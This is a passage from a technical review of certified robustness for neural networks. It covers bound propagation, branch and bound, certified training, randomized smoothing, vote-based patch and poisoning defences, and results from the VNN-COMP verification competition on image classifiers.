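Branch and bound can also divide the input range itself, which works best when the network has few inputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the limits from earlier splits to shrink this range. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and a case requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then neither input can be below 0, which removes three quarters of the original square. The method then recomputes the bounds on the hidden neurons over the smaller range. In one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass. On some benchmarks, the method reduced the number of cases by up to 96%.

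If branch and bound keeps splitting until no unstable neurons remain, the network is linear within each case and the optimised bound is exact. The search therefore ends with either a proof or a counterexample, which makes the method complete.

### Why the search can take exponential time

Thirty unstable neurons have 2³⁰ possible combinations of states, over a billion. Good bounds rule out most combinations early, but the worst case is still exponential, because a verifier for ReLU networks could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "p or q or not r".

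A network with one hidden layer can encode any such formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "p or q or not r" fails only if p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 minus the sum of one such neuron per clause, so for these inputs it equals 1 only if every clause holds. A second output is needed to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. It sums ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x, and each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

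The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast method for deciding all such questions about ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. Since a proposed solution is also easy to check by running the network on it, the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 by a reduction from 3-SAT.

### Training a network that certifies

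IBP rarely certifies networks trained in the ordinary way. Suppose one pixel drives 100 neurons, so that all of them shift together by up to 0.1, and a neuron in the next layer adds 50 of them and subtracts the other 50. The shifts cancel, so that neuron's value stays the same, but IBP treats the 100 neurons as independent and gives the sum a half-width of 100 × 0.1 = 10. This looseness builds up over successive layers until the ranges of all the classes overlap. Ordinary training doesn't discourage weights that cancel like this, because the loss it minimizes depends only on the scores for the training pictures themselves.

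Certified training computes the loss from the propagated bounds. Gowal and colleagues build a list of worst-case scores ẑ, with the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. They then train on

L = κ · loss(z, y) + (1 − κ) · loss(ẑ, y),

where z are the ordinary scores and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the true class too little probability. The second term can shrink only if the bounds move apart, so training settles on weights for which the simple interval calculation is fairly tight.

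Applying the full bounds from the start makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lower κ to ½ and raise ε to its target. They found the gradual rise in ε necessary, and often got better results by training for a larger ε than the one they tested. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 levels, they reached 32.0% certified accuracy, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier result. They did the final checking with an exact solver limited to ten minutes.

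In practice, training with IBP has worked best, even though its bounds are the loosest. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation from earlier research, that tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimise. It also cites a finding that training with IBP tightens a network's bounds, while training with other bounds does not.

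IBP training restricts the weights so strongly that clean accuracy drops a lot. Newer methods combine IBP with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture step by step, within the allowed limits, to raise the network's error. Adversarial training alone gives better clean accuracy and good resistance to known attacks, but verifiers cannot certify the resulting networks in reasonable time.

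An attack finds a loss that is at most the true worst case, and IBP computes one that is at least the true worst case. The MTL-IBP method trains on a weighted average,

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack),

where α is a setting between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the slopes of α-CROWN. SABR, another method, runs IBP on a smaller box around an attacked picture, so the bounds cover only part of the region the attacker could use. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper limit any more, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the whole region. The check needs branch and bound, since the networks no longer have bounds tight enough for IBP alone.

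The latest methods add a second network as a teacher. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) first uses adversarial training to train a teacher with the same architecture as the certified network. The certified network then learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features while tightening its own bounds. Melis and colleagues instead train the certified network to match the teacher's output probabilities. When they compared the two approaches in the same setup, matching outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy. Both papers report better results than earlier certified training.

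### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The clearest recent figures for CIFAR-10 come from networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 verification competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports their results on all 10,000 test images, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons in each layer.

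| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The table doesn't show which network is more robust at ε = 2/255. The wide network appears less robust, but the verifier left far more of its images undecided. If all the undecided images were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the smaller network. At 8/255 few images are undecided, so the low certified accuracy mostly reflects the networks' lack of robustness.

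Progress at the larger attack size has been slow. The best figure in the table, 35.5%, is 3.5 points above what Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. A network trained for ε = 8/255 also misclassifies more than four in ten unattacked pictures.

Comparing methods by a single pair of numbers can also mislead, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy through its settings. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared methods by their Pareto fronts, the results that no other setting of the same method beats on both measures. An automatic search tuned every method within the same budget, and many did better than in their original papers. SABR was generally best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Recent advances were smaller than the original papers suggested, particularly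 for large ε.

### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on the same problems every year since 2020. Verifiers are programs that try to prove or refute a stated property of a given network. Many of the problems concern the robustness of image classifiers, but others involve aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or controllers for physical systems.

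The organisers run all the programs themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 a program earned 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing if it ran out of time. One wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones, which discouraged guessing. The organisers scaled the scores so that the best program on each benchmark, a set of related problems, received 100. The regular track consisted of the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted for, and the others went into a smaller extended track.

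When two programs disagree, the one reporting a counterexample must produce it. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed range to allow for rounding errors, so they could count both a valid proof and a counterexample to the same claim as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. A counterexample that works only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earns points, but it can't be used to mark another program's proof as wrong.

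α,β-CROWN won both tracks, as it has won every edition since 2021. It scored 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track. Second, with 2,278.6, was Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built over two months with an AI coding assistant. Of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers marked one of its answers as wrong.

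Another entrant, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes, because it runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, with no branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. Part of the gap in proofs arises because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN also uses other refinements. Still, on these benchmarks a good attack finds most of the counterexamples, but proving that none exist takes much more work.

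### A proof about the network as it stands

Supporters of bound propagation see its main advantage as certifying the network people will use, with its actual weights. The network classifies the whole image in a single run, without a voting system or other wrapper that limits the classifier's input. The drawback comes in training instead, because making the bounds tight enough to certify well usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

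Bound propagation can also continue after a check fails, whereas in column voting more computing time cannot turn a failure into a certificate. If an interval bound fails, the verifier can try CROWN, then better slopes, then branch and bound. Each step uses more of the information in the weights, and the process can continue until it finds either a proof or an attack.

Exhaustive search can find attacks that ordinary testing misses. Gowal and colleagues give the example of a small network that seemed robust at ε = 0.1 on an image of a handwritten eight. A PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change to the image that made the network classify it as a two.

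A definite answer is guaranteed only if the verifier has enough time. On the six networks that Kaulen trained for the competition (four for CIFAR-10 and two for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs), α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

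## Which attacks and properties each kind can express

Vote counting works only against attacks that must leave some partial predictions untouched, and certifying a single label requires more than half of all partial predictions to be untouched. An attacker who controls Δ of N votes can cut even a unanimous true class to N − Δ votes and give a rival Δ, so N − Δ must exceed Δ.

Column voting on CIFAR-10 uses 32 bands. If the bands are 4 pixels wide, a 5×5 patch overlaps 8 of them. Two such patches placed well apart overlap 16 and could turn a unanimous vote into a 16–16 tie, which the true class wins only if it comes first in label order. Three patches placed well apart overlap 24, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction against them.

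If each copy shows only a small random sample of pixels, a few altered pixels scattered over the picture also leave enough votes unaffected. The same is true of a few poisoned training examples if the system trains many networks on separate parts of the data.

An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel, so it can reach all 32 bands. The rule then requires a margin above 64, but the largest possible margin is 32, so it can't certify any prediction. This is true however small ε is, because the rule counts every band that contains a changed pixel. Brightening the whole picture by one level out of 255 counts the same as replacing it with another picture. Most bands would probably keep their votes after such a small change, but proving this requires information about how the network responds to its input, which a counting proof doesn't use.

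Levine and Feizi ran an ℓ∞ attack on their own patch-certified model, using 500 CIFAR-10 test images. They had thought the model might be especially vulnerable because the attack affects every band at once. Its accuracy under attack was lower than that of an undefended ResNet-18, but not dramatically so. The votes are zeros and ones and have no useful gradient, so the attack targeted the average of the base classifier's softer class scores over all the bands. It counted as a success only if the actual vote was wrong. An attack on the votes themselves might do more damage.

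### Votes under random noise

Voting can still certify against an attack that touches every vote if the attack can shift the vote shares only slightly. Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise relies on this. If the attack is short compared with the noise's standard deviation σ, the noise distributions around the original and attacked pictures mostly overlap, so the vote shares can't differ much.

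A worst-case argument gives the exact limit. Suppose the base classifier returns the true label on 90% of the noisy copies, and the attack has Euclidean length r. The proof assumes nothing else about the classifier, so it has to cover the classifier that this attack would harm most. That classifier errs on the 10% of copies whose noise points furthest in the direction of the attack, because the shift raises the probability of those copies by the largest factor. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below 1.28 standard deviations, so this classifier is right whenever the noise in that direction is below 1.28σ. After the attack it is right only when the noise is below 1.28σ − r, and the share of correct votes falls to

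Φ(1.28 − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than 1.28σ. For σ = 0.5, the certified radius is therefore 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 leaves the true label with at least 61% of the votes.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, restate the general theorem of Cohen and colleagues. Let p_A be a lower limit on the share of the leading class and p_B an upper limit on the share of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change of Euclidean length below

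R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 this gives 0.64 again. If the runner-up has at most 5% of the votes and the rest go to other classes, the radius rises to 0.73.

Estimating these shares from samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, a user can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is above about 0.99993. The radius is then 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

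A radius of this size is of little use against patches. A 5×5 patch on a colour image can change 75 pixel values by up to 1 each, so the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to √75, about 8.7.

### The shrinking ℓ∞ radius

The usual way to get an ℓ∞ certificate from Gaussian smoothing is to convert the ℓ2 certificate. If an attacker moves each of d pixel values by at most ε, the change has Euclidean length at most ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every ℓ∞ attack up to size R/√d.

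A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and the square root of that is 388. Dividing by 388 reduces the radius of 0.64 to 0.0017, which is about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255. Pixel values in an 8-bit image file can't change by less than a whole level, so the certificate covers no ℓ∞ attack on such files. Even the radius of 1.9 from a unanimous vote shrinks to 1.25 levels.

The same conversion shrinks the radius much less on small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the radius of 0.64 becomes 2.9/255, which is more than the 2/255 that certified training researchers often use as a target.

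More noise would increase the radius, but the classifier also has to recognise the noisy images. Covering ε = 8/255 on a 224×224 image with a 90% vote share would require σ = 9.5, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give similar guarantees for other attacks, and they were right about some of them. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, works for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), and a discrete distribution works for sparse attacks. But in 2020 several papers found barriers to doing the same for ℓ∞.

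Blum and colleagues prove that any noise that protects every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ attacks must grow with the image. If smoothing protects every classifier, then no classifier can reliably tell the noise from the same noise shifted by an allowed attack, since a classifier that could detect the shift would change its vote. The noise must therefore spread widely in the direction of every allowed attack, compared with the attack's length. An ℓ∞ attack can have length ε√d, and there are at least d/2 such attacks at right angles to one another. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared noise in all these directions adds up to at least

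(ε²d²/800) · (1 − γ)/γ²,

where γ is the gap in vote share between the top two classes. Divided among d pixel values, this is a variance proportional to d, so an image with four times as many pixels needs noise with twice the standard deviation.

The formula shows how the required noise grows, but its constant is too small to rule out much at today's image sizes. With ε = 8/255, a gap of 0.8 and 150,528 pixel values, it requires a standard deviation of only about 0.24 per value, a fortieth of what the Gaussian method needs. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some other noise could do much better than Gaussian noise at this size.

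*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar result for a wide class of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. The largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing with such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate Gaussian noise achieves. For noise spread evenly over an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball, the limit shrinks faster, as 1/d.

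*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that, for two-class classifiers, no smoothing method that uses only the vote share of the correct class can certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d. The paper leaves open whether the limit is as strong with more classes.

The ℓ2 radius also has a limit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a 2021 proof that, for any continuous noise that is as likely to be z as −z, this radius is below 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds roughly the leading class's vote share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ for an image of any size. With σ = 0.5, the limit is about 2.5, or about four times the radius of 0.64 in the example.

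A method can get past some of these barriers by using more information than the vote share. One early algorithm computed many other statistics of the base classifier, but it was 100 times slower. A later method, double sampling randomized smoothing, also measures the vote share under a second, truncated noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), a review, reports a proof that this method can certify an ℓ2 radius proportional to √d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as images grow. But the larger radius depends on the second measurement, so a vote share of 90% alone is not enough to certify it.

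*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead assumes a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast the base classifier's output can change. The worst-case classifier in the derivation above switches abruptly from right to wrong. Under the bound, it can only change gradually, along a ramp of width 1/L, so the attack does less harm. The certified radius is never smaller than before.

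The gain depends heavily on L. With σ = 1 and a vote share of one half, an attack can move the share by at most 0.40 per unit of length without the extra assumption. The limit falls to 0.34 if L is 0.5, but is 0.398, almost unchanged, if L is 5. The method also needs a valid L for the network, so it can no longer treat the network as a black box.

### How bounds describe each attack

Bound propagation needs a description of the allowed inputs from which it can bound every first-layer neuron, but it doesn't need an untouched part. After the first layer, the calculation is the same for every attack. Each first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of pixel values before its ReLU, so bounding it means finding how far the attack can move that sum. Here are the bounds on that movement for a neuron with weights 3, −4 and 1, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

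| Attack | Largest possible shift | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | ε times the sum of the absolute weights | 0.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | ε times the Euclidean length of the weights | 0.51 |
| Patch over the first two inputs | At most the sum of the absolute weights under the patch | 7 |
| Any one input | At most the largest absolute weight | 4 |

An ℓ∞ attack needs only one box, in which every pixel value has a range of the same width. For a patch at a known position, Chiang and colleagues let each pixel inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and fix every other pixel at its actual value. They then run interval bound propagation on the resulting box.

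A certificate must hold wherever the attacker puts the patch. Even the smallest box containing every position would let every pixel range from 0 to 1, which allows any picture, so Chiang and colleagues use a separate box for each position and keep the worst margin. An n×n patch on an m×m picture has (m − n + 1)² positions, or 28² = 784 for a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 picture. Two separate patches would require a box for each of about 307,000 pairs of positions, whereas a column vote only needs Δ doubled.

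The ranges of neighbouring positions can be merged after the first layer to save training time. On MNIST with 5×5 patches, merging 16 positions at a time lowered certified accuracy from 59.7% to 38.3%.

A sparse attack may change any k inputs, and covering every choice of those inputs would take far too many boxes. Chiang and colleagues avoid this by changing only the first-layer bound. Changing k inputs can shift a first-layer neuron's value by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights, so the neuron's range is its unperturbed value plus or minus that amount. The later layers use the usual interval rules.

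This bound is valid but loose for two reasons. It allows each pixel to change by a full unit in either direction, although a white pixel can't get any brighter. It also allows a different worst-case set of k inputs for each neuron, although an attacker has to choose one set for the whole image.

The second kind is especially harmful in convolutional networks, where each neuron takes input from only a small window. A 3×3 filter on MNIST has nine weights, so with k = 10 the bound allows all nine inputs of every neuron to change at once, as if the attacker controlled the whole picture. Chiang and colleagues widened the first filters from 3×3 to 11×11 for this reason, but they still certified more images with a fully connected network, where each neuron takes input from the whole picture.

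The attack set must also match the attack the user has in mind. In the verification competition, Ladner and colleagues include problems for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values. The proposer picked the pixels at random in advance, so a proof for one pixel does not cover the other 50,175 pixels.

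Boxes can describe some changes that aren't attacks on pixels. One benchmark combines a digit classifier with a second network that generates sheared versions of a digit from a short list of numbers. The box limits those numbers, and the proof covers every picture the generator can produce within those limits. In another benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly, and the box gives each pixel its lowest and highest value over all the views within the allowed movement. Such a movement can change every pixel, so vote counting has no unaffected votes to rely on. The movements are tiny, though, for example 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

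A benchmark for text classifiers takes many reworded versions of a sentence and uses the smallest box that contains their numerical representations. The proof covers everything inside the box, but the box may leave out rewordings that nobody generated.

### Patches that are not square

A single column-vote certificate covers many patch shapes, because Δ depends only on how many columns the change spans. A certificate for a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 also holds for any change inside a vertical strip 5 pixels wide, even if the attacker alters all 160 pixels in the strip or places several patches one above another.

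The direction of the patch matters, however. A vertical line 25 pixels long and one pixel wide reaches only 4 bands of width 4, half as many as a 5×5 square of the same area. A horizontal line of the same size reaches 28 of the 32 bands, so no vote can certify against it. Voting on rows instead of columns reverses the two cases.

Interval certificates depend on exactly which pixels the patch covers. If a shape doesn't fit inside the certified square, the defender has to build new boxes and rerun the calculation. Chiang and colleagues did this for networks they had trained only on square patches. Most of the new shapes had as many pixels as the square, though some rectangles had slightly more. These are the certified accuracies for the largest patches, with 25 pixels.

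| Shape | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 59.7% | 30.3% |
| Parallelogram | 55.2% | 30.7% |
| Diamond | 53.6% | 30.1% |
| Rectangle, worst of several | 50.9% | 25.1% |
| Line | 32.4% | 29.0% |

Chiang and colleagues describe the transfer as surprisingly good, with losses of no more than 5 points in most cases on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. That fits the CIFAR-10 column, but on MNIST the loss is 27 points for the line and almost 9 for the rectangle. For patches of 4 pixels, certified accuracy on MNIST was slightly higher for lines than for squares. A network trained on squares may therefore be robust to other shapes, but the defender has to check each shape to find out.

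### Poisoned training data

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training examples instead of the picture the network classifies. The untouched-part rule also applies here, with parts of the training set in place of parts of the picture.

Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each and lets the networks vote. The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example, for instance on a number computed from its pixels, because otherwise adding one example could move many others to different parts. With such a rule, inserting or removing one example affects only one part and so changes at most one vote. Altering an example counts as a removal and an insertion, which may affect two parts.

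Suppose the system trains 250 networks, and 150 of them vote for the leading class and 41 for the runner-up. Each training example inserted or removed reduces the margin of 109 by at most 2. After 54 such changes the vote is at worst 96 to 95, so the prediction stays the same, but a 55th could change it. The poisoned examples can be anything, and the proof works for any kind of network. But each network trains on only 1/250 of the data, which is about 200 images on CIFAR-10.

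Smoothing can also cover a narrower kind of poisoning in which the attacker only changes labels. Levine and Feizi mention a concurrent certificate of this kind and note that it applies directly only to linear classifiers.

For bound propagation, the uncertain quantities are the weights. In 2024, Philip Sosnin and colleagues developed a method that tracks a lower and an upper bound on every weight through gradient-based training. These bounds contain the result of training on any allowed version of the data.

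Suppose training uses batches of 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, and limits each example's gradient for each weight to between −1 and 1. Replacing one example in a batch changes the average gradient by at most 2/100, so after the first step each weight is within 0.002 of its clean value. From the second step on, the method has a range for each weight instead of a single number, so the gradients of the untouched examples are uncertain too. Bounding those gradients as well makes the ranges widen faster. If the attacker can replace one example in every batch, the direct effect alone can shift a weight by as much as 2 over 1,000 steps.

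After training, the defender checks whether every network within the ranges gives the same answer. Long training makes this difficult, because any looseness in one step carries over to all the later ones. But the weight ranges can also cover an attacker who changes every training picture slightly, which vote counting can't do because such an attack reaches all 250 networks.

### Properties other than a stable label

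A vote count can establish that a label stays first, or among the first k, when part of the input changes. Bound propagation can establish any claim the user can write as limits on a network's outputs over a set of inputs. The competition run by Ladner and colleagues includes many claims that don't involve labels. In one benchmark, a network predicts the settings of a power grid, and the verifier has to prove that the predictions violate the grid's physical constraints by no more than a tolerance. In another, the verifier checks whether a network's estimate of an aircraft component's remaining life stays within an expected range.

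Some of these claims compare two inputs. One is monotonicity, which means that the output never falls when a given input feature rises. Database systems, for example, use networks to estimate how many records a query will return, and the estimate shouldn't fall when the query gets broader. To check this, a verifier runs two copies of the network, one on x and one on the larger input x + t, and looks for a nonnegative lower bound on the second output minus the first.

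Suppose the network computes 2x, and we compare its outputs at x + t and x, with x between 0 and 1 and t between 0 and 0.2. Linear bounds keep track of the shared x, so it cancels and the difference is 2t, which is never negative. Interval bounds treat the two outputs as unrelated numbers, the first between 0 and 2.4 and the second between 0 and 2, so they allow a difference of −2 and can't prove that the difference is never negative.

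The competition's standard format for properties couldn't express a claim about several runs of one network until the version released in 2026. That year's extended track included 50 monotonicity problems for aircraft collision avoidance networks.

Claims about control systems often have to hold everywhere, not just near a test example. One competition benchmark covers nine control tasks, each with a network that marks states of the system as safe or unsafe. The verifier must prove, over the whole allowed range of states, that every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraints and that the system never moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. For verification, this network is combined with the controller and the physical dynamics into a single network. The states have only two to six dimensions, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

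Another benchmark concerns the stability of a flying drone. The verifier has to prove a Lyapunov condition, under which an energy-like quantity keeps decreasing until the drone settles. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small trained network, so the proof applies to that approximation.

A user may also want to know how often a network fails on random inputs, without assuming an attacker. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses linear bounds to decide whether the output is positive with at least a given probability. Suppose the margin is 2x₁ + 3, as in the earlier example, but x₁ is now a standard normal variable. The margin is positive whenever x₁ is above −1.5, which happens 93.3% of the time, although an attacker who could choose x₁ = −2 would change the answer.

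For a real network, the method computes one linear function that is never above the output and another that is never below it. The probabilities that these functions are positive give lower and upper limits on the true probability. If the target lies between the two limits, the method splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases, as in ordinary branch and bound. It then bounds the probability of each case and adds the results. The next case it splits is always the one with the widest gap. Wang and Tsiotras prove that this is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and report better results than earlier methods on medium- to high-dimensional inputs.

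The probabilities are easiest to compute when the inputs follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the method may have to estimate them by random sampling, and the answer then holds only with high confidence. Random sampling can also estimate the failure rate of a voting system, as it can for any classifier, but it tests the whole system without using the vote count.

The table compares what each type of certificate can express, whether or not it would succeed on a particular network.

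| Attack or property | Counting votes | Gaussian noise on the input | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch anywhere | Yes, if more than half the votes are out of reach | Only if the change has a small Euclidean length | Yes, with one box per position |
| A few pixels anywhere | Yes, if each copy shows few pixels | Only if the change has a small Euclidean length | Yes, using the k largest weights |
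| Small ℓ2 change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small ℓ∞ change | No | Yes, but the usual radius shrinks as 1/√d | Yes, with one box |
| Slight camera movement | No | Only through its Euclidean length | Yes, with a box around the possible views |
| A few poisoned training examples | Yes, with networks trained on separate parts of the data | No | Yes, with ranges for the weights |
| Slight change to every training example | No | No | Yes, with ranges for the weights |
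| Monotonicity, safety of a control system | No | No | Yes |
| Failure probability on random inputs | No | No | Yes, with branch and bound over probabilities |

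## Certified accuracy against the same attack

Vote counting and bound propagation can both certify against small patches and against a few altered pixels, so researchers can compare their accuracy directly on these attacks. Two 2020 papers did so. Levine and Feizi compared their column voting with Chiang and colleagues' patch version of interval bound propagation (IBP). Chiang and colleagues compared their sparse version of IBP with random ablation, a 2019 voting method that shows the classifier a small random sample of pixels. In both comparisons, certified accuracy was higher with IBP on MNIST and with voting on CIFAR-10.

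### Five-by-five patches

Levine and Feizi chose the band width and the voting threshold on 5,000 validation images, then measured accuracy on 5,000 test images. They took the IBP figures from the earlier paper. The fifth column below is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified images that also got a certificate.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Share of correct answers certified | Reported GPU hours to train |
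|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IBP | 92.0% | 60.4% | 66% | 8.4 |
| MNIST | Column voting | 96.54% | 52.44% | 54% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | IBP | 47.8% | 30.3% | 63% | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Column voting | 83.82% | 57.58% | 69% | 2.5 |

IBP leads by 8 percentage points in certified accuracy on MNIST, and column voting leads by 27 on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 test images, the sampling error is under a point, so neither gap is due to chance.

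On both datasets, IBP certified about two thirds of the images it classified correctly. Nearly all of its drop in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from clean accuracy, which fell from 92.0% to 47.8%. Column voting lost only 13 points of clean accuracy, and it certified a larger share of its correct answers on photographs than on digits.

### Strips of digits and strips of photographs

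Column voting needs the bands to agree by a wide margin, which depends on how much information about the class a single narrow band contains. A two-pixel-wide band through a handwritten digit contains at most a few short pieces of stroke, which could belong to several digits. In a photograph, the colours and textures in a band may suggest the right class even without a recognisable shape. On CIFAR-10, voting with one-pixel-wide bands classified 72.6% of the validation images correctly and certified 50.9%.

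Wide bands work less well on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% for every width from 1 to 11 pixels. On MNIST it peaked at 53.2% with a width of 2, then fell to 21.5% at 6 and 8.2% at 9, although clean accuracy rose to 98.8%. Image size explains part of the difference. With bands 9 pixels wide, certifying against a 5×5 patch requires a margin of 26 votes, out of 28 bands in an MNIST image and 32 in a CIFAR-10 image.

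Abstention matters much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 because many bands of an MNIST image are completely black. It raised Levine and Feizi's best certified accuracy on the validation images from 22.20% to 53.22% on MNIST, but only from 57.36% to 58.08% on CIFAR-10.

Suppose a digit spans 16 of the 28 columns and the bands are 2 pixels wide. Then 17 bands contain part of the digit and 11 are black. If the 17 vote correctly and the 11 abstain, the margin is 17, which is more than the 12 needed for a certificate. If the black bands cannot abstain and all vote for the same wrong class, the margin falls to 6 and the certificate fails. Without abstention, IBP's lead on MNIST would have been about 38 points instead of 8.

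### The cost of interval training

Interval bounds on the class scores avoid overlapping only if no 5×5 region can influence the scores much. Digits are simple enough that a network can meet this condition and still classify well. Chiang and colleagues' best MNIST result for 5×5 patches comes from a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 255 neurons, which reached 93.96% clean and 61.97% certified accuracy. The 60.4% in the table is an average over this network and two small convolutional ones, so IBP can do slightly better than that.

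Photographs are harder to classify under this condition. The CIFAR-10 network in the table has five convolutional layers and 17 million weights. Its clean accuracy is about 89%, apparently with ordinary training, but 47.8% with interval training for 5×5 patches. With interval training for 2×2 patches, the same design reached 65.8% clean and 51.9% certified accuracy.

Chiang and colleagues compared three training strategies that differ in how many patch positions they cover. All-patch training computes the bounds for every position at each step and trains on the worst margin for each class. Random-patch training does this for a few randomly chosen positions. Guided-patch training uses a second network, a U-net, to predict the margin at each position, then picks one position per class, favouring those where the predicted margin is worst. Only a few positions matter for any one image, because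 at most one position per class sets the worst margin. Certification checks every position whichever strategy was used, so sampling during training doesn't invalidate any certificate.

The results below are for 5×5 patches, averaged over the three small networks, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Positions used in training | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified | GPU hours on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
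| All | 60.4% (92.0%) | 22.0% (33.5%) | 45.8 |
| 10, guided | 53.1% (95.0%) | 18.8% (37.9%) | 3.7 |
| 10, random | 49.6% (95.6%) | 18.6% (38.8%) | 0.8 |
| 1, random | 24.1% (96.9%) | 6.1% (43.6%) | 0.6 |

Covering more positions raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. Going from one random position to all of them raised certified accuracy by 36 points on MNIST but only 16 on CIFAR-10, and it lowered clean accuracy by 5 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

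Sampling also made it possible to train the large CIFAR-10 network. Training it on every position would have taken almost 15 days on the four GPUs used for all-patch training, which was beyond the researchers' budget. They instead used 20 random positions, which took 15.4 hours on one GPU. Despite the looser training, the large network reached 30.3% certified accuracy, compared with 25.0% for the best small network trained on all positions.

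### Network size and training budget

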